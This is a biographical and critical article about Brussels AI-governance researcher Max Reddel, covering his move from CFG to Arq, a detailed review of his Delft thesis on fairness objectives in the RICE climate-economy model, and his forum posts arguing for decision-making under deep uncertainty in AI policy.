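# Max Reddel: from climate policy modelling to the governance of advanced AI in Europe

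## Education, positions and public roles

Max Reddel is a policy researcher in Brussels. He leads Arq, a foundation that works on how Europe should prepare for the most capable AI systems. Until 2026 he directed the same work at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank on emerging technologies. He came to AI from climate policy. For his master's research at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, he used a computer model to study how the costs of climate change and of cutting emissions fall on different parts of the world.

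Reddel's work spans policy analysis and AI governance. Policy analysis systematically compares a government's options, usually by estimating the consequences of each and weighing them against one another. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, technical standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Reddel connects the two fields through deep uncertainty, a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible futures are, or which outcomes matter.

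Much of the public information about his career comes from his employers, who give his job titles more often than the dates he held them. A university record, a conference listing and a co-authored report establish some of the dates. For others, only the earliest and latest possible dates are known.

### Studies and first posts

Reddel's earliest documented post seems to have been chief communications officer of the Giordano Bruno Foundation (GBS) Switzerland. The Centre for Future Generations' biography, *Max Reddel*, says he worked there on communication and advocacy about extreme poverty, animal welfare and institutional decision-making, but doesn't give dates. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity in Basel, GBS Switzerland was an association in the same city and the local chapter of a German foundation. It transferred all its activities and funds to the charity in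 November 2015 and has been inactive since. Unless the biography uses the old name for a successor, Reddel held the post in 2015 or earlier, at least six years before he finished at Delft.

GBS Switzerland was part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. In 2014 it published a German-language newsletter and around 70 blog posts, ran talks at Swiss universities, and raised money. Together with a sister association, it allocated about 795,000 Swiss francs of donations that year, 62% of it as grants to other organisations. European Forum Alpbach's speaker page, *Max Reddel*, lists him as communications chief of "an international think tank", presumably a grander description of the same employer.

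CFG's biography credits Reddel with an academic background in AI, policy analysis, sociology, philosophy and cognitive science, but names no degree in any of them. The only degrees with a named university are his master's at Delft and a bachelor's in artificial intelligence at Radboud University, also in the Netherlands. The bachelor's is listed in *Max Reddel*, a profile on The Org, a website that collects company organisation charts. The profile describes him as still "pursuing" both degrees, which cannot be right for the master's, so it is weak evidence of when he completed the bachelor's.

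The Delft degree is much better documented. According to the university's record of his thesis, *Climate Justice Behind the Veil of Aggregation* (2022), he was in the master's programme in Engineering and Policy Analysis at the Faculty of Technology, Policy and Management, and graduated on 30 August 2022. J.H. Kwakkel and J. Zatarain Salazar supervised the thesis, and S.T.H. Storm sat on the graduation committee. In it, he examines how the recommendations of a climate-economy model change when the modeller stops adding gains and losses into a single total.

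Reddel specialised in modelling, simulation and gaming, where "gaming" means exercises in which players act out a policy problem. In 2021 he was an intern at Delft's HIPPO Lab. According to TU Delft's *HIPPO Lab*, the lab develops optimisation methods, some inspired by nature, for problems in which sectors, regions and generations have conflicting interests. Climate policy is one of its main applications, and his thesis addressed a problem of this kind.

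Around the time he graduated, Reddel also became Deep Uncertainty Lead at the Odyssean Institute, a small organisation that combines expert forecasting, simulation and citizens' deliberation to plan for catastrophic risks. CFG's biography and the Alpbach listing both place this post before his arrival in Brussels in November 2022. The institute dates its founding to 2022, so if the post ended before November, it lasted months at most, and he was presumably still finishing his thesis for part of that time. The institute also says that it developed its central method, the Odyssean Process, in 2023, when Reddel already had his job in Brussels. He may have left before the main work began, but it is just as possible that he kept the role for a while alongside the new one, since neither biography gives an end date.

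### The Centre for Future Generations

Reddel joined the think tank in November 2022, when it was still called the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). The date comes from *Announcing*, the Centre for Future Generations' undated notice of his promotion from researcher on advanced AI to head of the programme. In the notice, the centre credits him with "exceptional skills", an ability to reason from first principles and a gift for working with people. Because this praise comes from his employer, it is not an independent assessment.

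The 2024 European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in Austria, listed him as Advanced AI Director. He had gone from researcher to programme lead to director in about two years or less, although the last step may have been only a change of title. The listing still uses the think tank's old name. The new name was in use by December 2025, when *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gave it as the affiliation of Reddel and three of his co-authors.

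The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) describes itself as a "think and do tank" that helps policymakers anticipate and govern rapid technological change. It writes reports, briefs officials and politicians in private, holds events and argues for particular measures, mostly to the institutions of the European Union. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists programmes on advanced AI, neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions (proposals such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). CFG also has an incubator for short projects. Steven Schuurman, who co-founded CFG with Laurens de Groot, chairs the board. De Groot, the academic Ian Goldin and Cressida Pollock are also members. Thomas Lingard, previously head of sustainability at Unilever, became chief executive in March 2025.

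CFG was well funded for a Brussels think tank of its age. Two philanthropic foundations provided its first funding. Its policy is to refuse primary funding from governments and companies, and any funding from political parties. In 2025 it employed the equivalent of 35 full-time staff and spent €7.28 million, against an income of €5.58 million. It covered the €1.7 million shortfall from reserves, which CFG calls a planned use of money from earlier grants. For 2026 it aimed to find more funders and stay at its current size.

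According to his Centre for Future Generations (CFG) biography, Reddel's job as director was to set the programme's strategy, oversee its research and lead its policy initiatives. The subjects included cooperation between countries, the design of new institutions, the geopolitics of AI, and compute governance, which means governing AI through control of chips and data centres. CFG's team page, *Advanced AI*, lists seven people besides him. Daan Juijn, David Janků and Bengüsu Özcan were researchers, with Juijn specialising in computational governance. Alex Petropoulos, Bálint Pataki and Eva Behrens worked on policy, and Aaron Maniam was a senior fellow.

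Reddel's role as programme director shows little about who wrote the programme's reports. For example, the geopolitics report of December 2025, which CFG produced with the research organisation RAND, has eleven authors from RAND, CFG and several universities and institutes. Maximilian Negele of RAND and Juijn of CFG are listed first, and Reddel is eighth. He was a co-author and also headed the CFG team that contributed to the report, which is a different responsibility from drafting the argument. Much of the programme's output is similarly hard to attribute.

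### The founding of Arq

In 2026 the board of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) decided to move its advanced AI portfolio into a new foundation, Arq, headed by Reddel. According to *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, the board reasoned that preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had gone from "a niche concern to a mainstream priority" in the European institutions, and that such a fast-moving field needs its own organisation. The RAND and CFG report uses AGI to mean AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work.

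This reason is plausible, though it comes from an organisation describing the success of its own cause. The announcement does not mention money, but CFG's accounts show that it was spending more than it took in and did not plan to grow. A team that hoped to expand might well want a separate budget under those conditions, though this is a guess, since nothing CFG has published makes that connection.

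The announcement is undated, but the spin-out took place between December 2025 and June 2026. The December 2025 report still lists Reddel at CFG. Europe 2031 (2026), a fictional scenario about a continent that fails to respond to AI, appeared in June 2026 and names Arq as the employer of two of its authors. Its *About* page describes Arq as a Brussels think tank that focuses on preparing Europe for transformative AI.

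CFG says that Arq will be "financially and operationally independent". This means that Arq has to find its own funders and can no longer draw on CFG's income or reserves. It also hires its own people and chooses its own projects, without direction from CFG's management. Reddel takes on more than he did in his old job, because a programme director inside a larger organisation can leave much of the fundraising, payroll and legal responsibility to others. CFG's rules on acceptable donors do not automatically apply to Arq. The announcement does not disclose Arq's funders or budget, so outsiders cannot yet judge its financial independence as they can judge CFG's from its annual report.

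Several of the old team went with him. Juijn became Arq's director of research and Petropoulos its chief of staff, according to an event page of the Brussels AGI Collective, a discussion group on advanced AI and Europe. Another of the group's pages, *Future-Proofing Europe*, also lists Janků at Arq. The scenario *Europe 2031* was an early sign of how the new organisation might use its freedom. Juijn and Petropoulos contributed in a personal capacity, and the authors did most of the work in their free time, but Arq paid for expenses such as the website and professional translation. The scenario is not an Arq report, still less one by Reddel.

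CFG says it will keep working on AI alongside neurotechnology, biotechnology and climate interventions. Its annual report, which its chief executive signed in July 2026, still presents advanced AI as one of its four programmes. Arq intends to continue the work begun at CFG and to expand into how ready institutions are for the most advanced systems and how well societies could withstand the disruption. The two organisations are likely to write for some of the same officials.

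### Roles outside his main job

CFG's biography of Reddel dates from his time as a director there, before the spin-out. It lists four outside roles but does not show which ones he kept afterwards.

The most substantial of these roles is Reddel's seat on the board of the Talos Network, an organisation that recruits and trains people for careers in European AI policy. It grew out of Training for Good, a charity that Cillian Crosson founded in 2021 and that later split in two, according to Conrad's *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. Fellows take an eight-week course and spend a week in Brussels meeting officials and researchers. Many then take a paid placement of about six months at a think tank or public body. The Talos Network reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into work that contributes directly to advanced AI policy and safety. This figure is much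 better evidence of where fellows end up than of what Talos contributed, because some of them would have found such jobs anyway. A commenter on the network's fundraising appeal raised a related question, whether its fellows do more to reduce risk from AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired.

Talos expected to need €2.5 million in 2026. Most of its money had come from one American funder, Coefficient Giving, and the network was looking for others, partly because European governments can be wary of taking on staff funded by a single foreign donor. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a recommended grant of $129,000 for the fellowship (*Talos Network*, 2026).

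Reddel's employer, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), was also one of the organisations that took Talos fellows. CFG's *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) introduced three fellows, two of whom joined the Advanced AI team. If Reddel was already on the Talos board by then, he was helping to oversee an organisation that supplied junior staff to the programme he ran. The Org's profile confirms the board seat, but like the biography, it describes him as CFG's director, so it is no more up to date about his role there.

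In two of his other roles, Reddel has provided expert judgement. He is, or was, a forecaster on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of the Forecasting Research Institute, which repeatedly collects predictions about AI capabilities, policy and effects on society so that researchers can see how expert opinion shifts over time. He also took part in a Delphi study to assess and rank global risks from AI, for the AI Risk Index project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. His participation shows that the organisers considered him an expert, but both projects pool his answers with those of other participants, and his Delphi role lasted only as long as the study.

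Reddel's fourth role, the closest to government, was as an expert member of the Responsible Innovation and Technology Coalition, a group under the EU's Intergenerational Fairness Strategy that advises the European Commission on governing new technologies fairly over the long term. Its members have no say over legislation. CFG's annual report lists the coalition among the expert groups CFG belongs to, so the place may have been the think tank's rather than Reddel's own. If so, he probably gave it up when he left for Arq.

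## A model of fairness in climate policy

In his master's thesis, Reddel asked how much a climate-economy model's recommendations depend on the modeller's idea of a good outcome, especially on whether the model counts climate damage separately or only as part of a total.

### What a total leaves out

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy, greenhouse gas emissions and the climate. The economist William Nordhaus introduced DICE, one of the best known, in 1992. DICE treats the world as a single economy, while its successor, RICE, divides it into regions. Reddel used a version of RICE with 12 regions, including the United States, China, India and Africa.

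His version moves forward in ten-year steps. In each step, labour, capital and technology produce economic output, and production releases carbon dioxide. Some of the gas stays in the atmosphere and traps heat. Warming then destroys part of the output, and measures to cut emissions use up another part:

$$Y_{net} = Y_{gross} \cdot (1-\Lambda) \cdot (1-\Omega)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the share of output spent on cutting emissions, and $\Omega$ is the share lost to climate damage. People consume some of what remains and invest the rest, which becomes capital for the next time step. Cutting emissions early therefore leaves less to consume and invest in the first decades and more in later ones, so a modeller needs a way to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

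The usual way is to compute welfare. For one region, up to period $t$, it is

$$W_c = \sum_{i=1}^{t} U(C_i) \cdot R_{c,i} \cdot L_i$$

where $U(C)$ is the utility people get from consumption, $R_c$ is a discount factor that determines how much each period counts, and $L$ is the population. Adding up the regions gives one number for the world, and the best policy is the one with the highest number.

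A policy can raise total welfare while making some regions worse off. If it adds 10 units of welfare in Europe and removes 6 in Africa, the total rises by 4. Someone who sees only the total can't tell this apart from a policy that adds 2 in each place. Jafino, Kwakkel and Taebi (2021), in *Enabling assessment of distributive justice through models for climate change planning*, argue that adding up welfare over all people and the whole planning period can make existing injustices worse. The total takes some account of poverty, since an extra dollar normally adds more utility for a poor person than for a rich one, but gains in one place still offset losses in another.

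This matters for climate policy because the biggest emitters are often not the countries most at risk. Reddel cites a 2016 study by Althor and colleagues, who found that 20 of the 36 highest-emitting countries were among the least vulnerable to climate change, while 11 of the 17 lowest-emitting countries were among the most vulnerable.

### Two earlier theses

Reddel combined the work of two previous Delft students. In *Disaggregating the costs and benefits of climate action*, Kulkarni (2020) argued that DICE treats climate damage as acceptable until it hurts the economic total, and proposed scoring damage separately. That study used one region and one principle of distributive justice. In *Accounting for Distributive Justice in Integrated Assessment Models*, Tjallingii (2021) turned RICE into a Python simulation model called PyRICE and compared policies across 12 regions under four principles,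 but did not examine the effect of separating damage from welfare. Reddel tested this separation under all four principles, after reorganising the PyRICE code during his internship so that others could extend it more easily.

The separate score for damage, which he calls welfare loss, has the same structure as welfare:

$$W_d = \sum_{i=1}^{t} V(\Omega_i) \cdot R_{d,i} \cdot L_i$$

$V(\Omega)$ is the disutility of damage, meaning how bad the damage is for people. Damage has its own discount factor $R_d$, so a modeller can give future damage more weight than future consumption.

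The curve for $V$ is an odd choice. Reddel uses $V(\Omega) = \Omega^{1-\tau}/(1-\tau)$, with $\tau$ between 0.001 and 0.6, so each additional unit of damage adds less disutility than the one before. At $\tau = 0.6$, doubling the damage raises the disutility by only about 32%. A measure of people's aversion to severe damage should give each additional unit more weight, not less.

Damage now counts in two scores, once by itself and once through lost consumption, and an economist might also object to this as double counting. Reddel never adds the two scores, so no total counts the same loss twice. But a search with a damage objective will tend to favour policies that limit damage, which affects how to read his results.

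### Eight definitions of a good policy

A problem formulation is the set of objectives that a modeller gives a model to optimise. Reddel wrote eight, with an "aggregated" and a "disaggregated" version for each principle. The aggregated version counts damage only through the consumption it destroys, while the disaggregated version also gives damage its own objectives. All eight aim for high welfare and as few ten-year steps as possible with warming above 2°C. The table shows what each adds.

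| Principle | Aim | Added in the combined version | Added again in the separated version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total wellbeing | Nothing | Welfare loss |
| Sufficientarian | Fewest people below a minimum | Number of people below a consumption threshold; largest shortfall | Welfare loss; number of people above a damage threshold; largest excess |
| Egalitarian | Least inequality | Gini index of consumption | Welfare loss; Gini index of damage |
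| Prioritarian | Best outcome for the worst-off | Lowest income per person | Welfare loss; highest damage per person |

The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The consumption threshold starts at a World Bank poverty line of 3.20 US dollars a day and rises as a region grows richer. The damage threshold is 5% of consumption, roughly the fall in GDP during the 2008–2009 recession. All the damage objectives except welfare loss use damage as a share of consumption, since the same loss in dollars is harder on a poor region.

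Reddel uses "prioritarian" loosely, for an objective that is closer to maximin. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (2022) gives the standard distinction, in which maximin counts only the worst-off group, whereas prioritarianism adds up everyone's utility and gives the worse-off extra weight. Akoluk, Zatarain Salazar and Verbraeck applied five principles to RICE at about the same time as Reddel. Their paper, *Distributive justice principles for integrated assessment models* (2022), lists prioritarianism separately from the "Rawlsian" principle, named after the philosopher John Rawls.

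### How the search worked

A policy in PyRICE consists of four global settings: the savings rate, the year of net-zero emissions, and the starting discount rates for consumption and damage. It cannot have rich regions cut emissions first or send money to poor ones, although these are the obvious ways to make climate policy fairer.

One policy is rarely best on every objective, so Reddel looked for Pareto-optimal policies. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. This gives a list of policies with different trade-offs, and somebody still has to choose among them.

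Reddel first identified a set of bad futures so that he could look for policies that would hold up in them. He ran the model through 30,000 scenarios, using the policy from Nordhaus's original model each time. The scenarios differed in nine assumptions, such as population growth, fossil fuel reserves and how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. He grouped the results by the shape of their paths over time and kept the worst groups, which contained 4,350 scenarios. A separate search for worst cases found 59 scenarios, only one of which was new, bringing the total to 4,351.

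He then picked four reference scenarios that differed from one another as much as possible, sampling 10 million of the more than 15 trillion possible sets of four. The choice wasn't ideal because three of the four ended up close together on welfare and welfare loss.

Reddel used an evolutionary algorithm to search for good policies in each reference scenario. The algorithm simulates a batch of candidate policies, keeps those that no other candidate beats on every objective, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. He ran each search twice, from different random starting points. With eight formulations and four scenarios, that makes 64 runs, as his methods chapter states, but his results chapter reports 32. Data are also missing for two runs of the separated egalitarian formulation, which had the most surprising results.

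The number of policies the searches found ranged from 12 for the combined utilitarian formulation to 53,124 for the separated egalitarian one. Reddel reduced each list to between 12 and 18 policies and tested the remaining policies on the same 50 bad scenarios.

### What made the most difference

On most measures, including welfare loss, warming and industrial emissions, separating damage from welfare changed the results more than switching from one ethical principle to another. The separated versions generally did better, with warming more often below 2.5°C. The exception was welfare, where the choice of principle mattered more. The utilitarian and sufficientarian policies had the highest welfare scores, which were nearly identical.

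Some of these results follow from the study's design. Reddel concedes that it is unsurprising for a search with damage objectives to find policies with less damage. Every formulation also included welfare and the 2°C objective, which limited how much the principles could differ. He kept welfare in because he expected a search for equality alone to allow very low welfare, and he thinks purer versions of the principles would have differed more.

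The algorithm could also change the discount rates, so it could improve a policy's welfare score by lowering the rate, without changing anyone's consumption. The utilitarian and sufficientarian policies all ended up with a consumption discount rate of around 0.1%, the lowest available. Part of their lead on welfare may therefore come from how welfare was scored. The same could be true of the separated versions' advantage on welfare loss. Warming and emissions don't depend on either rate, so they are better evidence that separating damage changes the policies themselves.

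Reddel compared the United States and Africa under the utilitarian and prioritarian formulations. In the United States, consumption per person depended more on whether damage had its own objectives than on the principle. The principle mattered more for consumption per person in Africa and for damage per person in both regions. These mixed results are an important qualification for a thesis about who bears the damage, but they appear only in an appendix.

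His second finding is about how welfare and welfare loss move together. Under the egalitarian and prioritarian policies, the lowest welfare mostly went with low welfare loss. The summary confusingly lists a "correlation between low welfare and high welfare loss", which is closer to the reverse. High welfare, under any principle, could go with a little welfare loss or a lot. If this is right, it is a good argument for reporting damage separately, because the welfare score alone doesn't show how much damage there is.

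An earlier study by Marangoni and colleagues found a clearer negative relation between the two. Reddel suggests that his treatment of $\tau$ and his separate discounting of damage may explain the difference. But he gives conflicting accounts of $\tau$, writing in the discussion that a higher value lowers welfare loss and in an appendix that it raises it.

### Equality and "shared misery"

The combined egalitarian formulation did best of all eight formulations on most measures apart from welfare. All but one of its selected policies reached net zero in 2065, the earliest year the model allowed. The separated egalitarian formulation did worst on almost every measure, and some of its policies delayed net zero until as late as 2221.

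Tjallingii had found that egalitarian policies cut emissions slowly, the opposite of Reddel's combined result. Reddel attributes the difference to the objectives. Tjallingii's egalitarian search used only Gini indices, for several years, while Reddel's used one Gini index alongside welfare and warming. A fairly small change in the formulation seems to have moved egalitarian policies from nearly the worst to nearly the best, so neither thesis can settle whether egalitarianism is a good guide to climate policy.

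Reddel calls the poor result of the separated version "shared misery". A simple invented case shows how it comes about. Suppose climate damage costs one region 2% of its consumption and another 10%. The Gini index adds up the differences between all pairs of regions and divides by twice the number of regions squared, times the average:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}} = \frac{8 + 8}{2 \cdot 4 \cdot 6} \approx 0.33$$

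If emissions rise until both regions lose 12%, the Gini index falls to 0, a perfect score, even though average damage has doubled and both regions are worse off. (Reddel's printed formula leaves out the average, $\bar{x}$, but it also gives 0 in this case.) No policy can beat this outcome on equality of damage, so a search for Pareto-optimal policies can keep it however badly it does on everything else. The sufficientarian and prioritarian formulations avoid this problem because their damage objectives improve only when somebody's damage falls.

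Philosophers call this problem levelling down, meaning that everyone becomes equal because those who were better off lose. *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* explains that the usual solution is to accept some inequality, for example when it benefits the worst-off. Reddel proposes the simpler solution of dropping the Gini index of damage and keeping only welfare loss. He expected this to give better results but did not test it.

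The separated egalitarian search may also have worked better than its scores suggest. Adding an objective makes the list of Pareto-optimal policies longer but shouldn't remove the good options. For every policy on the combined list, a perfect search would find one on the separated list that does equally well on all the original objectives. Reddel compared the median results of 12 policies he had selected from 53,124. His results show that a typical policy on the short list was bad, but they don't rule out good ones on the full list.

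### Objections to the models

Some economists doubt that IAMs should guide policy at all. Reddel cites Robert Pindyck, who argues that the models create an illusion of precision and can fool policymakers into thinking the forecasts are scientific. He also cites Nicholas Stern's criticism that they cannot adequately represent the economics of a climate crisis. Other critics point out that RICE leaves out climate tipping points and assumes a single planner for the whole world. Reddel calls RICE's economic theory overly simple and outdated. He chose the model partly because it is a common benchmark and runs fast enough for many simulations, and he hoped that the lessons would carry over to more detailed models.

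He answers the charge of false precision by exploring many possible futures instead of making point predictions. The choice of futures mattered a great deal. Over three centuries, the median number of ten-year steps above 2°C was between 21 and 25 in the four reference scenarios, depending on the formulation, but between 0 and 6 in 50 random ones. This only partly answers Pindyck. The scenarios vary the inputs but not the basic equations, which include Nordhaus's standard damage function, so running more scenarios won't correct any errors in those equations.

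Reddel overreaches when he suggests that modellers should pay less attention to the choice of damage function. In a preliminary analysis, he found that the ethical principle mattered more than the damage function, and in the thesis he found that separating damage mattered more than the principle. He infers that separating damage also matters more than the damage function. He draws this conclusion "reluctantly", and rightly so, because he never compared the two directly.

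He is more careful about what his model can show about justice. It covers only the distribution of benefits and costs. It leaves out whether the negotiations are fair and whether all the affected groups have a voice. He also did not try to include redress for past wrongs, although he thinks a model like his could include it.

His main reply to the critics is that modellers shouldn't choose the objectives by themselves. He argues that there is no correct way to frame the problem, so decision-makers and the people affected should help decide what the model optimises, and decision-makers should weigh the trade-offs once they have seen the results. This would bring the ethical choices into the open. It doesn't settle who should make them, a question he raises himself, and he admits that it could lead to more disputes and even deadlock. He still prefers that to a utilitarian assumption that nobody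 has discussed. But the "shared misery" result shows how much power the modeller would keep. A minister choosing from his short list of separated egalitarian policies would have had mostly bad options, largely because of one badly chosen objective.

### Later work at Delft

At least one later student used Reddel's version of the code. In the Delft thesis *Decarbonisation in PyRICE*, El Malki (2022) used "PyRICE 2022" and credited it to Tjallingii and Reddel. Jan Kwakkel supervised both students' theses, and El Malki defended in December 2022, less than four months after Reddel. El Malki aimed to show whether emissions fall because the economy uses less energy or because the energy is cleaner, which RICE does not distinguish.

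El Malki found RICE poorly documented and could not trace the origin of a constant in PyRICE that helps determine how quickly emissions per unit of output change. This makes some of the assumptions behind Reddel's results hard to check, though it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

The Delft researchers then built a new model, JUSTICE. Its code repository dates from September 2023 and was still receiving updates in April 2026, according to *JUSTICE* (2023) on Ecosyste.ms, a listing of open-source projects. Biswas, Osika and colleagues, including Reddel's supervisors Kwakkel and Zatarain Salazar, describe a version of the model in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The economic part comes from RICE50+, a descendant of RICE with 57 regions, and the climate part from a separate model, FAIR.

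Like Reddel's work, JUSTICE addresses fairness and multiple objectives. It also lets regions act as separate agents, which removes one of the limits he named. But there is no sign that it reuses his code, and Biswas and colleagues do not cite his thesis. The overlap probably comes from the research group, where Tjallingii and Akoluk were working on fairness in RICE before Reddel finished.

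## The case for planning under deep uncertainty

In 2023 Reddel wrote two posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about the kind of methods he used in his thesis. He describes the series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, as an introduction for AI governance researchers who want to add computer models to their tools. The first post, "Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty", appeared in March and explains the methods. The second, "Rebooting AI Governance", applies them to AI.

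Reddel was already working on AI in Brussels by then, so the posts can't show what first drew him to the subject. He says he wrote the second one because people had asked him how the methods would work on particular problems, and because he specialised in AI governance and wanted others to get started. He doesn't explain why he specialised in it, but the posts show how much of his approach to climate policy he brought with him.

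### From complexity to robust policies

Reddel starts from the premise that in political problems the facts are in dispute, the parties want different things, and they may not even agree on what the problem is. He thinks models can help, but not traditional economic ones, which tend to assume that people are alike, rational and perfectly informed, and that the economy settles into equilibrium. He prefers agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow their own rules and affect one another. In a model of an epidemic, for example, the individuals can differ in age, health and social contacts, and the modeller can see how the disease spreads and which measures slow it down.

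Even a better model leaves the modeller uncertain, and the argument depends on how uncertain. Reddel uses a five-level scale common in the field. At level 1, the future is clear enough for a single forecast. At level 2, people can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes. At level 3, they can rank the outcomes by likelihood but can't put numbers on them. At level 4, they can list the outcomes but not rank them, and at level 5 they can't even list them. Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5, and Reddel thinks it is more common than most people realise.

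He concludes that deep uncertainty makes expected-utility reasoning "virtually useless". To calculate expected utility, an analyst multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, which is hard when the parties accept neither the values nor the probabilities. In decision-making under deep uncertainty (DMDU), the analyst instead runs the model through many possible futures to find those in which a policy fails, and keeps the objectives separate, as Reddel did with climate damage. The aim is a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures.

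The parts of this argument are easier to separate than Reddel's presentation suggests. Agent-based models and DMDU can each be used without the other, and his own thesis applied DMDU methods to RICE, an economic model of the kind he criticises. "Virtually useless" is also too strong. Disagreement about probabilities matters only when it changes the choice of policy, so it doesn't matter if one policy comes out best under every probability that anyone proposes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, from RAND, makes the more modest claim that relying on predictions in these conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

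### An example of regret

Reddel's first post aims to minimise "plausible future regret". Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves in some future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Suppose a government is choosing between two policies, with invented scores for how well each turns out:

| Policy | Good future | Bad future | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
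| B | 70 | 50 | 30 |

In the good future, B falls 30 short of A. In the bad one, A falls 50 short of B. A government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible therefore picks B, and it doesn't need to know how likely either future is. With expected value, the choice depends on the probability $p$ of the good future. A is better when

$$100p > 70p + 50(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.625$$

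Two advisers who gave the good future a 55% and a 70% chance would recommend different policies, but they might still agree on B as the choice neither would regret very much.

A well-known weakness of the regret rule is that an option nobody wants can change which policy it selects. Adding a policy C that scores 130 in the good future and −40 in the bad one makes the largest regrets 50 for A, 60 for B and 90 for C. The rule then switches from B to A, although nothing about A or B has changed. Whoever draws up the list of policies therefore has some control over the result.

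Minimising regret is one way to define robustness. In the second post, Reddel calls a policy robust if it performs satisfactorily across many futures. This can be tested by setting a minimum score and counting how often each policy reaches it. With a minimum of 40, B passes in both futures and A in one. He notes that there are stricter definitions, and that the choice between them can depend on how averse people are to risk on each outcome. For instance, they may accept a gamble on growth but not on deaths.

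### The debate over probabilities

One commenter objected that minimising regret focuses too much on the worst case, and may mean giving up huge gains or ignoring bad outcomes that are far more likely. This is partly unfair, because the largest regret and the worst outcome are different things. If A scored 140 in the good future, the rule would choose A over B, even though A still scores 0 in the bad one. But the commenter is right that the rule doesn't account for likelihood. In the original example, it would choose B even if the bad future had a one-in-a-million chance. Reddel agreed that planning around wildly unrealistic cases would be counterproductive.

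The commenter thought that considering only plausible futures, the obvious remedy, would mean drawing an arbitrary line between plausible and implausible ones. Reddel called the objection justified. He pointed to research on selecting scenarios, the sets of scenarios that climate experts write by hand, and the option of letting the people affected help decide. These could make the choice better informed and more legitimate, but somebody would still have to make a rough judgement of probability to decide which futures are too unlikely to consider.

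The commenter suggested a weaker rule, which would reject a combination of measures only if it does worse than some alternative under all reasonable assumptions. Reddel found that easier to accept but wanted to go further. The commenter admitted that the weaker rule might not exclude anything, since even research can be misused.

Another reader asked why ignorance should stop anyone from calculating expected utility. If there are $n$ possible outcomes and no reason to favour any of them, each can have a probability of $1/n$. In the reader's example, an action would produce 1,000, 500 or −500 units of utility, and doing nothing would produce 0. With equal probabilities, the action has an expected utility of about 333 units, so it seems clearly better. Reddel replied that a very risk-averse person might still prefer to do nothing. This doesn't answer the example, because the reader had stipulated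 that the units were utility with no non-linear effects, which leaves no room for extra risk aversion.

He had a better point when he asked what equal probabilities would mean for something like population growth, which can take any value in a range. The reader answered that tiny differences in growth rarely matter for a decision. But the problem also arises with large differences, as the two policies above show. With two futures at 50% each, A is worth 50 and B is worth 60. If an analyst splits the good future into fast growth and slow growth, and the scores stay the same, equal weights make A worth about 67 and B about 63. The recommendation changes from B to A because the analyst listed the futures differently. Splitting a future this way doesn't affect regret.

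Another reply in the thread, which Reddel endorsed, was that real evidence hardly ever balances exactly. A researcher might end up at 51% for one side and, after switching to equally reasonable assumptions, at 49%. If the stakes are high, a major decision then depends on numbers that the researcher more or less made up. Nerland, another commenter, argued that when reasonable people's probabilities lead them to different decisions, they should try to agree on what to do instead of on assumptions. They can look for actions that would make sense whatever they learn later, and for the information that would change the rest of the plan. This seems a better defence of DMDU than the claim that nobody can assign probabilities.

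Reddel qualified his criticism. He wrote that he was "still a Bayesian at heart", meaning someone who treats beliefs as probabilities, and that he would keep calculating expected utility in daily life. His complaint, which is much easier to defend than "virtually useless", was about analysts who run a complicated model for a handful of scenarios and report a weighted average, even though many uncertain inputs interact in ways the average can hide.

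Towards the end of the exchange, Reddel explained that DMDU researchers usually sample all their uncertain inputs evenly to avoid missing important parts of the range. The reader pointed out that this was more or less the $1/n$ proposal, and Reddel agreed that it fitted rather well. He may have conceded too much, because an analyst can sample evenly just to cover the range, without believing that every value is equally likely. But this distinction disappears once the analyst summarises the results with an average, a median or the share of futures in which a policy succeeds. Reddel compared medians in his thesis, so his sampling worked like a set of probabilities there, whether or not he believed in them.

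### Applying the method to AI

In *Rebooting AI Governance*, Reddel argues that DMDU suits AI because technology and society shape each other, stakeholders' interests conflict, the future is deeply uncertain, and policies have to survive rapid change. He proposes an agent-based model in which the agents might be AI developers, regulators, the public and perhaps AI systems themselves. He organises the model's inputs and outputs using XLRM, a standard framework named after the four kinds of information it needs.

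| Part | Meaning | Some of Reddel's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| X | Uncertainties outside the policymaker's control | Speed of capability gains; number of secret AGI labs; computing power needed to run AGI |
| L | Policy levers | Monitoring the chip supply chain; audits; licences; better security at labs |
| R | Relations inside the model | How developers respond to regulation; how public opinion changes |
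| M | Measures of success | Harm from AI systems; fairness; compliance costs; international cooperation |

The procedure is close to the one in his thesis, but the final test is much larger, often using tens of thousands of futures. Reddel warns against using the economics of his thesis, however. A model like DICE depends on market equilibrium and perfect foresight, so it would be a poor guide to a sudden jump in AI capabilities, when people might be surprised or panic.

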